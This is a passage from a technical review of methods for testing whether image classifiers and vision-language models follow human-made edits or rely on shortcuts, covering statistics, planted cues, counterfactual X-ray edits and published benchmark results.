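
These intervals assume that the edits are independent, which is false if several come from the same original. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for such data, which account for how similar a model's results are within each group. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. Suppose 100 digit edits come from 20 originals, five from each, and the model follows either all five edits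 of an original or none of them. The test then has only 20 independent results, so the standard error of a 60% follow rate is 11 points instead of 5. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered errors are also unreliable in small tests, where only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave correct intervals. Using one edit of each kind per original avoids the problem for the follow and hold rates. If an original has several class-preserving partners, the analysis has to treat them as a group.

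When two models are tested on the same edits, they should be compared edit by edit. An edit scores 1 if only B follows it, −1 if only A does and 0 otherwise. The average for the two example models is 25 points, but its precision depends on how much their successes overlap. If B follows all 60 edits that A follows and 25 more, the approximate 95% margin is ±8.5 points. If A follows all 15 of the edits that B misses, the margin is ±14. Treating the two results as independent gives ±12 in both cases. The comparison should include only originals that both models labelled correctly, so that both are scored on the same edits.

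*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that checking whether two models' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute for computing an interval for the difference between them. Suppose a third model follows all 60 edits that A follows and 12 more. Its interval, 63–80%, overlaps A's interval of 50–69%, but the interval for the difference is roughly 6 to 18 points, well above zero.

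These intervals describe one trained network. Retraining the same design from a different random start can give very different results. When Dankworth and colleagues retrained VGG-16, a large image network, on attacks that break their digit rules, several runs failed to converge, and the F1 score had a standard deviation of 0.253 over five runs. Supporting a claim about a design or training method therefore requires testing several trained networks, however many edits are used to test each one.

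### Keeping only the edits that fooled a model

A confidence interval does not correct for a biased choice of edits. Selecting edits by a model's answers makes that model's follow rate meaningless and can reverse its comparison with another model. Suppose model B follows 85 of 100 class-changing edits and model A follows 60. If the experimenter keeps only the 15 edits that B failed to follow, B scores 0%. If A's failures are unrelated to B's, A follows about 9 of those 15, or 60%, and wrongly appears to be the better model.

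Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured such effects on language tasks. They used each of 18 models in turn as the "adversary", training simple classifiers on its internal representation of the text and removing the test examples that were easy for these classifiers. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining examples. In one task with three possible answers, most models scored 80–90% on the full test set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary, and a model did especially badly when it shared its starting point with the adversary.

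The filtering also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed. The same would probably happen with digits. A shape halfway between a 3 and a 5 is more likely to produce a "wrong" prediction than a clear 5, so keeping only the edits that fooled a model would select too many images with doubtful labels.

Gardner and colleagues allow trying a model only on a handful of early edits, before the main editing begins, to learn which kinds of edits are worth making.

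## Ruling out other causes of a wrong prediction

Suppose an editor turns a 3 into a 5, most raters read the result as a 5, and the classifier still predicts 3. The classifier may be using a shortcut, such as the amount of ink or a mark at the edge of the image. But the edited digit might also look unlike anything in the training set, have an ambiguous shape, or lie so close to the classifier's decision boundary that almost any small edit would change the prediction. These explanations imply different results on further images, so an experimenter can test them.

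### Odd images, ambiguous shapes and fragile boundaries

Edits often leave marks that ordinary handwriting lacks, such as the grey remains of a faded stroke. The class-preserving partner controls for this because it carries the same kind of marks. If the marks confuse the classifier, it should make about as many errors on the partners as on the class-changing edits. Many of its wrong answers should also be digits that people see in neither the original nor the edited image. If the classifier gets the partners right but keeps predicting the original digit after class-changing edits, its errors have another cause.

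Human votes on the edited digits provide a control for ambiguity. If a classifier follows 80% of the edits on which all raters agree but 40% of those on which a quarter of them disagree, ambiguity explains many of its errors. If it follows about 45% in both groups, ambiguity explains few of them.

To check whether the error comes from a fragile decision boundary, the experimenter can make twenty copies of the edited image, add a little random noise to each, and classify them. If the classifier predicts "3" for eleven copies and "5" for nine, the original prediction could easily have gone the other way. If it predicts "3" for all twenty, the error is stable. The noise has to be random because a deliberate search for the most damaging small change would alter the prediction of almost any undefended model.

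An adversarially trained model can make a stable error on a clear digit with ordinary-looking marks because it ignores small changes in general, so such an error doesn't prove that the classifier uses a shortcut. A stronger test is to add, remove or swap the suspected cue while leaving the digit unchanged. If the prediction changes with the cue but not after equally large irrelevant changes, the cue influences the classifier.

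### Planted cues

It is hard to tell whether a test for shortcuts works on ordinary data, because nobody knows for certain which shortcuts a classifier has learned from it. Planting a known shortcut in the data makes it possible to check the test's result. Jacobsen and colleagues created shiftMNIST for this purpose in their 2018 paper on excessive invariance. In one version, every training image has an extra pixel on its left border whose position indicates the digit, and the test images lack this pixel. In the other version, each digit has its own type of background texture during training, and the test images pair digits and textures at random.

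The experiment used two networks trained in the ordinary way, a ResNet, which is a common convolutional design, and a fully invertible network, which keeps all the information in the image until the last step.

| Planted cue | Network | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border pixel, removed for the test | ResNet | 0% | 73.80% |
| Border pixel, removed for the test | Invertible | 0% | 57.09% |
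| Texture, shuffled for the test | ResNet | 0% | 87.83% |
| Texture, shuffled for the test | Invertible | 0.18% | 73.71% |

The invertible network had a test error of 0.39% when trained on plain MNIST, compared with 90% for guessing, so it can learn to recognize digits. It mostly did not learn to do so when the border pixel was available.

Removing a cue is a weaker test than swapping it for another class's cue. Every training image had a border pixel, so an image without one is new to the network. The errors show that the network relied on the pixel being there, but not that the pixel's position determined the predicted digit. Moving the pixel to the position that stands for another digit would test this directly, because a network that relies on the position should then predict that digit.

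The texture version does swap the cue. If all ten textures are equally common, a network that uses only texture will be right about 10% of the time, when the shuffled texture happens to match the digit. The ResNet was right on 12.17% of the images, which suggests that it relied on texture almost completely. The share of predictions that matched the texture would be better evidence than the error rate, since a busy background can also make digits harder to recognize. Another useful control is a network trained with random textures from the start. If it classifies the digits well, the textures don't make them too hard to recognize.

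Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, planted cues in images to compare three kinds of network. One cue was a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels, put in a different place for each class. The other was the brightness of one region, which they changed according to the class, but the architecture comparison they report uses the patch. After training, they subtracted each network's accuracy on clean test images from its accuracy on images with the patch. An earlier version of the study, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025), used the same patch and lists the datasets as MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

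Accuracy was nearly perfect with the patch and much lower without it. Convolutional networks had the smallest drop on all four datasets. Multilayer perceptrons, which connect every pixel to every unit in the next layer, had the next smallest, and vision transformers had the largest. A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles and compares them, normally with a positional encoding that marks where each tile came from. Suhail and colleagues suggest that this encoding makes the patch's position easy to learn. Their results support the idea, since transformers without the encoding performed much more like convolutional networks. The paper's opening summary instead describes transformers without the encoding as particularly prone to the shortcut, but its conclusion agrees with the results.

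This ranking may not apply to other cues. A transformer without information about where its tiles came from will have difficulty using a cue based on position, but it could still learn one based on brightness. Training settings also matter. Higher learning rates, which make the network change more at each training step, produced larger drops, and Suhail and Sethi found that long training strengthened the reliance on the patch. A fair comparison of architectures therefore requires trying several learning rates for each.

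### Toggling a cue in faces and X-rays

Removing a pacemaker from a chest X-ray without disturbing the anatomy around it is much harder than moving one white pixel. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) do this in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, using a diffusion model and a pacemaker classifier that is separate from the classifier under test.

1. Add noise to the X-ray, but stop while much of its structure remains.
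2. Estimate what the clean image would look like. If the noisy image is √a times the clean image plus √(1 − a) times the noise, subtracting the estimated noise and dividing by √a recovers the clean image. With a = 0.64, for example, a pixel of 0.5 and noise of 0.2 give 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, and (0.52 − 0.12)/0.8 = 0.5.
3. Use the pacemaker classifier to calculate which changes to the estimate would make the pacemaker disappear, with a penalty for moving away from the original image.
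4. Remove a little of the noise while making a small change in that direction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left. In the second half of the process, restore the original image wherever the estimate is close to it, so that changes stay within a small region.

An earlier method ran a whole denoising process at every step to get a clean image, and took about 12 hours to edit 1,000 face images. Step 2 uses a single estimate instead, which reduces the time to 46 minutes.

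To check whether the edits reveal shortcuts, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on three sets of X-rays. The share of patients with cardiomegaly who had a pacemaker was 100%, 75% or 50%, depending on the set. The table gives each classifier's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The last three columns show how the edits changed each classifier's confidence that the patient had the disease, which ranges from 0 to 1.

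| Training patients with the disease who had a pacemaker | AUROC, same bias as training | AUROC, balanced test | Average size of change | Pacemaker removed | Pacemaker added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The fall in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.58 shows that the most biased classifier depends on something that the balanced test set lacks, but it doesn't show what that is. If patients with pacemakers also tend to have text markers on their X-rays, the classifier could be relying on the markers. Removing only the pacemaker from an X-ray tests whether the prediction depends on the pacemaker itself.

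The direction of a change helps distinguish a shortcut from a side effect of editing. In the last row, the edits still changed the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.12 after balanced training, but the increases and decreases almost cancelled out. This looks like a general disturbance from editing rather than an effect of the pacemaker. In the first row, removing pacemakers lowered the confidence and adding them raised it, as expected if the classifier used them as a shortcut.

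Tests should also both add and remove the suspected cue. In a similar test on collapsed lungs, where the suspected cue was a chest drain, removing drains lowered the most biased classifier's confidence by only 0.04, but adding them raised it by 0.22, so testing removal alone would have nearly missed the shortcut. Removal may have had little effect because traces of the drain remained, or because the classifier could still use other evidence. For example, a digit classifier might predict 8 if an image has either two loops or a certain corner pixel. Erasing the pixel from a real 8 would not change the prediction, but adding it to a 3 would change the prediction to 8.

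The method's main weakness is that the image generator can learn the same correlation as the classifier. If pacemakers and enlarged hearts usually occur together in its training data, removing a pacemaker might also shrink the heart. For the medical images, Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease. They acknowledge that some edits still change more than the intended feature.

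Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, added a control for the effects of editing in general. Their classifiers looked for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the planted shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam, which enters through the patient's back in a PA view and through the chest in an AP view. The team selected training images to create ten levels of bias. Effusion appeared in 17.9% of PA images and 9.9% of AP images at the lowest level, and in 81.0% and 0.6% at the highest.

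They then used a generative model to turn each test image into the other view. As a control, they altered the originals with mirror flips, slight geometric distortions and colour shifts, none of which change the view. The share of effusion predictions that changed with the view rose from 11% at the lowest level of bias to 47% at the highest, while the share that changed in the control stayed roughly flat. On real images, the classifiers' AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.84, and it declined much less clearly as the bias grew.

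The flat control shows that the biased classifiers weren't just more sensitive to every alteration. But it doesn't match the real edit closely, because only the view edits passed through the generator, which may leave traces in the image. A closer control would pass each image through the generator without changing the view. The generator's traces are unlikely to explain the whole rise, since the same generator made the edits at every level of bias, but they might explain part of the 11% at the lowest level. Some of that 11% may also be a real effect of the view, because effusion was still nearly twice as common in PA images.

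It is less certain that the edits preserved the disease. When Xing and colleagues evaluated their generator separately, other classifiers predicted the intended view for 99.6% of the edited images but the original effusion label for only 72.6%. These classifiers also make mistakes on real X-rays, so the generator isn't responsible for all of the mismatches. In another check, six classifiers judged the same set of edits meant to add or remove effusion, and their estimates of the share that had worked ranged from 32% to 47%. Human raters can easily settle such questions for digits, but X-rays would require radiologists.

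### Deleting pixels

Deleting pixels can suggest cues that nobody had thought of, which toggling can't do because the experimenter must already suspect a particular cue. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of pixels that lets a classifier reach the same decision when all other pixels are masked. They mask a pixel by replacing it with its average value across the dataset. If f(x) is the classifier's probability for a digit and τ is a threshold, such as 0.7, the subset S must satisfy f(x_S) ≥ τ, where x_S is the image with everything outside S masked.

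Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so the method works backwards. It tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, permanently masks the one whose removal lowers f least, and repeats until no pixels are left. It then restores pixels in reverse order until f reaches τ. For an MNIST digit, this takes 784 + 783 + … + 1 = 307,720 evaluations of the classifier. Removing any single pixel from the resulting subset would make f fall below τ, although a smaller subset may exist elsewhere. Masking this subset and starting again can reveal others, so the method could find both the loops and the corner pixel when a classifier accepts either as evidence for an 8.

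On MNIST 4s, the pixel subsets that were enough for a convolutional network to recognize a 4 were mostly connected strokes covering a small part of the digit. Those for a multilayer perceptron were spread across the whole digit. One network's subsets were usually not enough for the other, even though both had similar accuracy. The convolutional network is therefore more likely to mistake another character for a 4 if that character shares one of these strokes, and an experimenter can test this prediction with edits.

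Carter, Jain and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the same idea to CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. They kept the 5% of pixels that survived longest in the backward search, about 51 per image, blacked out the rest, and trained new networks on the reduced images. These are the results for ResNet18, one of the three designs they tested.

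| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.17% |
| Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.76% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.96% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.27% |
| Full images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.08% |

Four people who tried to classify 100 of the selected images were right only 19.2% of the time. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people.

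The third row shows that a network can learn to score about 95% on reduced CIFAR-10 images that contain no recognisable object. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a network recognises objects the way people do. However, the result may overstate how much information the 51 pixels contain by themselves. They were selected because they supported the prediction of a network given the full image, so a new network could partly be learning to infer that prediction from the pattern of pixels. Random pixels avoid this problem, and a network given them still reached 51% accuracy, about five times the rate for guessing.

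These results don't show which pixels a network uses to classify a full photograph. The second row shows that the selected pixels are sufficient for the network used to select them, but that network may normally rely on other evidence as well. The subsets are also specific to individual networks. When the pixels were selected using one ResNet18, a second ResNet18 trained on the same full images classified only 25.8% of the reduced images correctly. An image that is 95% black is also far stranger than a digit with 25 changed pixels. To find out whether a subset matters in ordinary use, the experimenter has to change those pixels in the full image and compare the effect with that of changing equally many others.

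### A decision table

The example below combines the checks for a digit classifier and one suspected cue, a border pixel like the one in shiftMNIST. The experimenter starts with 100 digits that the classifier labels correctly and makes three versions of each: a class-changing edit, an irrelevant edit of the same size, and a cue toggle that moves the border pixel to the position for another digit. Raters agree on all the labels. The toggle column gives the share of predictions that switch to the digit that matches the pixel's new position. As a control, the experimenter moves the pixel to a position that matches no digit, and this changes only 2% of predictions.

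| Class-changing edits followed | Irrelevant edits held | Toggles followed | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 96% | 2% | The classifier follows the digit on these edits, with no sign that it uses this cue. |
| 92% | 96% | 60% | The class-changing edits probably altered the cue too. Repeat them with the cue fixed. |
| 92% | 55% | 2% | The classifier recognises the new digits but is too sensitive to irrelevant marks. |
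| 92% | 55% | 60% | Both kinds of edit may have altered the cue. Repeat them with the cue fixed. |
| 30% | 96% | 2% | The classifier is too invariant, but this cue is not the reason. |
| 30% | 96% | 60% | The classifier uses the cue as a shortcut, and it often outweighs the digit. |
| 30% | 55% | 2% | Editing itself may be confusing the classifier. The errors are not evidence of a shortcut. |
| 30% | 55% | 60% | The classifier uses the cue, but other problems may cause many of the errors. |

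The most likely explanation for the second row is that the class-changing edits moved the cue along with the digit, although the results may look like those of a classifier that uses both. If an edit turns a 3 into a 5 and leaves the border pixel alone, the digit indicates 5 and the pixel still indicates 3. Moving the pixel on an unedited digit creates the same kind of conflict. A classifier that follows the pixel in 60% of one set of conflicts should not follow the digit in 92% of the other. It is hard to move a border pixel by accident while editing a digit, but easy to change a cue such as the amount of ink.

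In the fifth row, the classifier could be using a cue that nobody has toggled yet, or training may have taught it to ignore all kinds of small changes. Sufficient input subsets can suggest more cues to toggle. Testing an undefended model of the same design on the same edits helps check whether training is the cause. If that model's predictions follow most of the edits, the special training is the more likely cause.

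## How classifiers have done on edited images

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues compared an undefended model with five protected ones on the same class-changing edits to digits. The undefended model gave the new class for most of the edits drawn in full ink but for only a third to a half of the fainter ones, and every protected model did worse on every kind of edit. In more recent tests, vision-language models asked about edited pictures often give the answer that was right before the edit.

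### Six digit classifiers

The undefended model was an 18-layer ResNet. Two of the defended models were adversarially trained, one against changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel (ℓ∞) and the other against changes of up to 2 in straight-line distance (ℓ2). ABS ("analysis by synthesis") learns a separate generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding every pixel to black or white. ℓ0-Sparse represents the image with a small number of wave patterns, which helps it undo changes to a few pixels.

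All six classifiers labelled 99% of unedited digits correctly, so their agreement with people on the class-changing edits is close to a follow rate. The table lists this agreement as "follows". "Resists" is the share of test digits that a classifier still labelled correctly when an attack searched for the most damaging change within a limit. For ℓ0, the limit was 25 pixels.

| Model | ℓ0: follows | ℓ0: resists | ℓ∞ 0.3: follows | ℓ∞ 0.3: resists | ℓ∞ 0.4: follows | ℓ∞ 0.4: resists |
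|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| ABS | 58% | 43% | 14% | 8% | 18% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 56%* | 0% | 0% | 92% | 16%* | 7% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 63% | 0% | 77% | 8% | 60% |
| ℓ0-Sparse | 38% | 45% | 19%* | 8% | 27%* | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, straight-line | 27%* | 40% | 5%* | 1% | 19%* | 0% |

An asterisk marks edits outside the range that a model was meant to resist. For example, every ℓ0 edit changes some pixels by more than 0.5, which is outside the range for the model trained on changes of up to 0.3. Within that range, the model was trained to keep the old label even where people see a new digit, so its 0% at 0.3 is expected. Its 16% at 0.4 is more surprising. The model resists hardly any attacks of that size, yet it also fails to switch to the new digit on most of the edits, so it is both too sensitive and too invariant.

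The two models that resist most attacks follow none of the ℓ∞ edits at 0.3. The trade-off between resisting attacks and following edits is weaker for ℓ0 edits. Binary-ABS resists the most ℓ0 attacks but follows more edits than two less resistant models. The model trained on ℓ∞ changes is no more resistant to ℓ0 attacks than the undefended model, yet the share of edits it follows is 24 points lower.

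The attacks are a more demanding test than the class-changing edits, because they target each model's weakest point, while Tramèr and colleagues made the edits without reference to any model. The undefended model's 0% therefore doesn't mean it would fail on every class-preserving edit. Its hold rate on partners of matching size could be high, but the study didn't measure this.

All six models follow fewer edits at a limit of 0.3 than at 0.4. The edits at 0.3 change the image less but still change what people see, so a classifier is more likely to keep its old answer. For Binary-ABS, rounding explains most of the result because it removes nearly the whole edit under either limit. Only pixels that were grey to begin with can round to a different value after the edit.

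The six models differ in both design and protection, so it is hard to tell what caused the differences in their results. Tramèr and colleagues therefore trained several networks of the same design to ignore ℓ∞ changes, each up to a different limit between 0 and 0.4. The higher the limit, the fewer class-changing edits the network followed. A second series, trained to ignore changes with a limited sum over all pixels, gave the same result on ℓ0 edits. The certified model that almost never changed its answer fits this pattern.

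As the training limit increases, networks start to follow fewer edits before they gain much resistance to attacks. Resistance to attacks of size 0.3 was 0%, 6%, 92% and 93% for training limits of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The network trained at 0.2 had almost no resistance at size 0.3, yet it followed fewer edits of that size than an undefended model did. Even training limits below 0.1 somewhat reduced how often networks followed edits.

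### How far to trust the percentages

The table includes edits whose new label had only a plurality of the votes. The undefended model's 80% is 44 of 55 images. Probably 48 edits reached the 70% threshold, and no whole number out of 48 gives 80%. The figures at 0.3 also fit 21 images, not the 14 that reached the threshold. The figures at 0.4 fit 37 images, except ABS's 18%, which should probably be 19% (7 of 37).

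With so few images, the undefended model's 95% intervals are wide: 68–88% for ℓ0 edits, 17–55% at 0.3 and 36–67% at 0.4. The differences between models are somewhat more certain because all of them classified the same edits. On ℓ0 edits, the undefended model followed 12 more than ABS, the best protected model. That lead is 22 percentage points, with a margin of between ±11 and ±20 depending on how many edits both models followed. At 0.3, the undefended model followed seven edits and two of the protected models followed none, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. It followed only three more than ℓ0-Sparse, which could easily be chance.

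The ℓ0 result is fairly reassuring for ordinary classifiers, because the undefended model's prediction usually changed with the digit. If the seven edits without a clear majority were all among the model's 11 failures, it followed 44 of the 48 clear ones, or 92%. If it followed all seven, it followed 37 of the 48, or 77%. The faint edits are a weaker test of whether the model follows the class rule, since they leave the old digit visible.

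The 2019 version of the study by Jacobsen and colleagues used a different undefended model as its baseline, and that model did much worse. It followed 54% of the ℓ0 edits and none of the ℓ∞ edits at 0.3. ABS and the model trained on ℓ∞ changes both did slightly better than this baseline on ℓ0 edits. So the claim that every protected model does worse depends on the choice of undefended model. The series of networks with a single design is better evidence that protection itself causes the invariance.

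A later rerun in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) supports this. It tested a small convolutional network on 100 handmade edits that Tramèr and colleagues had released. The network's labels matched people's on 80.0% of the edits after ordinary training and 57.9% after adversarial training, while its resistance to attacks of size 0.3 rose from 0% to 88.9%.

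These scores probably overstate how often the networks followed an edit. If the 100 images are the 50 handmade edits at each of the two ℓ∞ limits, only about 57 changed the digit most people saw, so a network that never changed its answer would score 43%. In that case, the ordinary network followed at least 37 of the 57 (65%), but the adversarially trained one may have followed as few as 15 (26%).

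### Keeping the output fixed

Ordinary networks look much more invariant when the edits can be large. Jacobsen and colleagues showed this in 2018 with metameric sampling, which changes what an image shows while keeping the network's output the same. It uses an invertible network, like the one in the shiftMNIST experiment, which turns an image into class scores plus many other numbers that don't affect the prediction. The method combines the class scores from one image with the other numbers from a second image, then runs the network backwards to find the image that produces that combination.

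In a simple example, a network takes two pixels, a and b, and computes a class score, a + b, and a difference, a − b. The first image, (0.9, 0.1), has a class score of 1.0, and the second, (0.2, 0.6), has a difference of −0.4. The only image with both values is (0.3, 0.7). It resembles the second image, in which b is darker than a, but the network gives it the same class score as the first.

The method worked on both MNIST and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This shows that the network ignores much of what people see. It doesn't give a follow rate, because the method fixes the output in advance, and it doesn't show that the network would miss small edits.

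Adversarial training may make a model more invariant to small edits but less invariant to a complete change of content. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which it was hard to find images of different classes to which an adversarially trained model gave nearly the same class scores.

In an artificial task from the 2019 paper, a classifier must separate points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It measures distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. Those ten usually account for only about 2% of the squared distance, so its accuracy is close to 100%. But ignoring them makes the classifier both excessively invariant and excessively sensitive. Changing only those ten coordinates can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer. Enlarging those ten and shrinking the others can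 change its answer for a point that stays on the outer sphere.

### Making classifiers disagree

Also in 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, in *Controversial stimuli*, compared classifiers by creating images on which two of them disagree and asking people what they saw. The models had a separate output for each digit, so they could report two digits in one image or none. To make an image that model A reads as a 7 and model B as a 3, the method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise this score:

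min{A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7)},

where A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the presence of a 7. Suppose A gives 0.95 to "7" and 0.02 to "3", while B gives 0.85 to "3" and 0.10 to "7". The score is then the smallest of 0.95, 0.98, 0.85 and 0.90, which is 0.85. Images counted as controversial from 0.75 upwards. Like the images that Wei and colleagues generated, these can show which model is closer to human judgement but can't give either model's error rate.

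Thirty people viewed 720 of these images, made using nine MNIST models, and 100 ordinary test digits, and rated how likely each digit was to be present. When the two models used to make an image had learned only to map images to labels, the image was often a meaningless pattern in which both models confidently detected digits. ABS predicted the human ratings best. Three other models came next, including the one adversarially trained with a limit on straight-line distance, and the rest did significantly worse. None of the models predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

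This ranking seems to conflict with the edit results, where ABS and the straight-line model both did worse than the undefended ResNet. The likely reason is that patterns made from noise test whether a model detects digits where there are none, while class-changing edits test whether it keeps predicting the old digit. But starting from noise doesn't fully explain the ranking, because ABS kept its lead when Golan and colleagues started from real test digits. On unaltered test digits, ABS predicted people's judgments less well than the models that only map images to labels.

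A second experiment used 60 people and seven models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The best model learned to classify the photographs and also learned what they look like. The adversarially trained models came second, but on the controversial images alone, these models and the best one did not differ significantly.

### Photographs

For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues gave an argument but ran no comparable test. In their goldfinch example, the version with a pineapple is a straight-line distance of 19 from the original. A change of that size spread over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by about 5% of its range, which is hard to notice. The same change concentrated on a patch of 55 by 55 pixels alters each value by about 20%, enough to replace a small object.

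Jacobsen and colleagues give a similar example in which replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry is a smaller change (23.2) than a nearly imperceptible one (24.3). A classifier that ignored every change up to 24.3 would still answer "tennis ball" after the ball was gone. They concede that this photograph is ambiguous because it contains two objects. In 2020, no classifier of such photographs could resist changes nearly that large, so the examples were a warning about future models. The problem may have been more immediate for CIFAR-10, where some defences were designed to ignore changes of 32/255 per pixel, which can be enough to turn one class into another.

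In *Make it SING*, Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026) study what ordinary photograph classifiers ignore. The last step of a typical classifier multiplies a list of features by a table of weights to get the class scores. A standard ResNet50 for ImageNet turns 2,048 features into 1,000 scores, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any score. These directions span the null space. The researchers construct images whose features differ only in these directions and use a vision-language model to describe the difference.

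In one study, attributes relevant to the class ended up in ResNet50's null space, where they can't influence the prediction. A vision transformer pretrained with DINO, which learns from images without labels, preserved the meaning of the class better. The study's method is a newer method related to metameric sampling, and it can't provide a follow rate either. The descriptions also depend on a second model, so human raters would have to confirm that the class changed.

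### Vision-language models

Small edits that change the right answer have exposed large errors in vision-language models. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the cleanest of three such tests.

One test set has 554 pairs of pictures in which an edit changes the number of some part, such as giving a rabbit four ears, and people checked every pair. The 16 models tested on it include GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5. *Vision Language Models are Biased*, the study with the five-legged puma, tested five models from 2025 on altered animals, logos, flags, game boards and other patterns. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used five kinds of edits, including one that replaces the tumour region of a brain scan with one from a different type of MRI image.

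| Test | Who answered | Originals right | Edited pictures right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzahrani and colleagues | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| *Vision Language Models are Biased* | Average of 5 models | 100% | 17.05% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |

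Sonnet 5's two scores imply a follow rate of roughly 46–49%, depending on whether the few originals it got wrong are ones whose edited versions it got right. Across the 16 models, 77% of the wrong answers on edited pictures were the usual count. Poor counting alone would spread the wrong answers over more numbers. The models gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with a part removed, but only 22–36% of those with a part added, so they apparently overlook a missing leg more easily than an extra one.

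The models seem to fail even though they have the information they need. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, a simple classifier trained on activations from the models' image-processing component counted legs with 95.26% accuracy, although the full models scored 2.12% on the altered animals. Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word such as "animal" made almost no difference, which suggests recognising the subject in the picture is enough to trigger the usual answer. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. So did a warning that some pictures were altered.

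Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off in their main test, so the scores may understate what these models can do. Turning it on raised scores by only 3.8 points on average for the four open models they tried. The comparison with single models also somewhat favors humans, because each human score is based on the majority answer of 25 people. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

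The results from Sun and colleagues are harder to interpret because their prompts, as a deliberate stress test, draw attention to the usual answer before asking the question, and because the models got more than a fifth of the original images wrong. Enlarging the relevant region helped the two closed models but did little for several open ones, or made them worse.

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested edits that should not change the answer. They made about 14,000 checks on a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, using multiple-choice questions about pictures. Shifting, cropping or rescaling a picture changed 6–8% of the answers, and rotating it changed 12%. At least one edit changed the answer for 37.6% of the pictures, but that figure grows with the number of edits tried. These rates also include wrong answers that became right, so subtracting them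 from 100% does not give an exact hold rate.

Writing a message such as "Answer is X" on the picture changed 19.2% of the answers, compared with 6.4% for random text and 4.3% for an empty box. The message is better seen as a misleading instruction than as a meaning-preserving edit. Without such a message, the model usually kept its answer, whereas the models in the counting tests failed to follow about half or more of the edits. Vision-language models may therefore be more prone to excessive invariance than to excessive sensitivity, although the tests used different models and questions.

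Wani and colleagues compared models' internal activations before and after each edit. They found that written messages could move the activations almost as far as switching to an unrelated picture, even when the answer stayed the same. Larger models were more accurate, but their activations moved at least as much.

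## Why training favours shortcuts and whether retraining removes them

A classifier can ignore the class rule and still do well because training depends only on whether its answers match the labels. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. In shiftMNIST, where the position of a border pixel indicates the digit, a network that uses only this pixel can give the correct label a probability of 0.999 on every training image. Its loss is 0.001, so also learning the shapes of the digits could lower the loss by no more than that. Jacobsen and colleagues argued in 2018 that cross-entropy therefore does not push a network to use everything in the image that depends on the class.

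This explains why a network may learn only one good cue, but not why that cue is so often the wrong one. Simplicity bias seems to be part of the reason. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe it as a tendency to favour cues that are easy to fit when several cues predict the label. For example, the position of one pixel is much easier to fit than all the ways people draw an 8.

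Held-out images from the same source don't reveal that a network relies on a shortcut. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, selected chest X-rays so that every patient with an enlarged heart had an AP view and every healthy patient had a PA view. A network trained on them scored 97.9% on validation images with the same link, but 39.6% on test images that reversed it. A network using only the view would have got nearly all the reversed images wrong, so this one also used other evidence, but the view usually outweighed it.

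### A model with one defining feature and one shortcut

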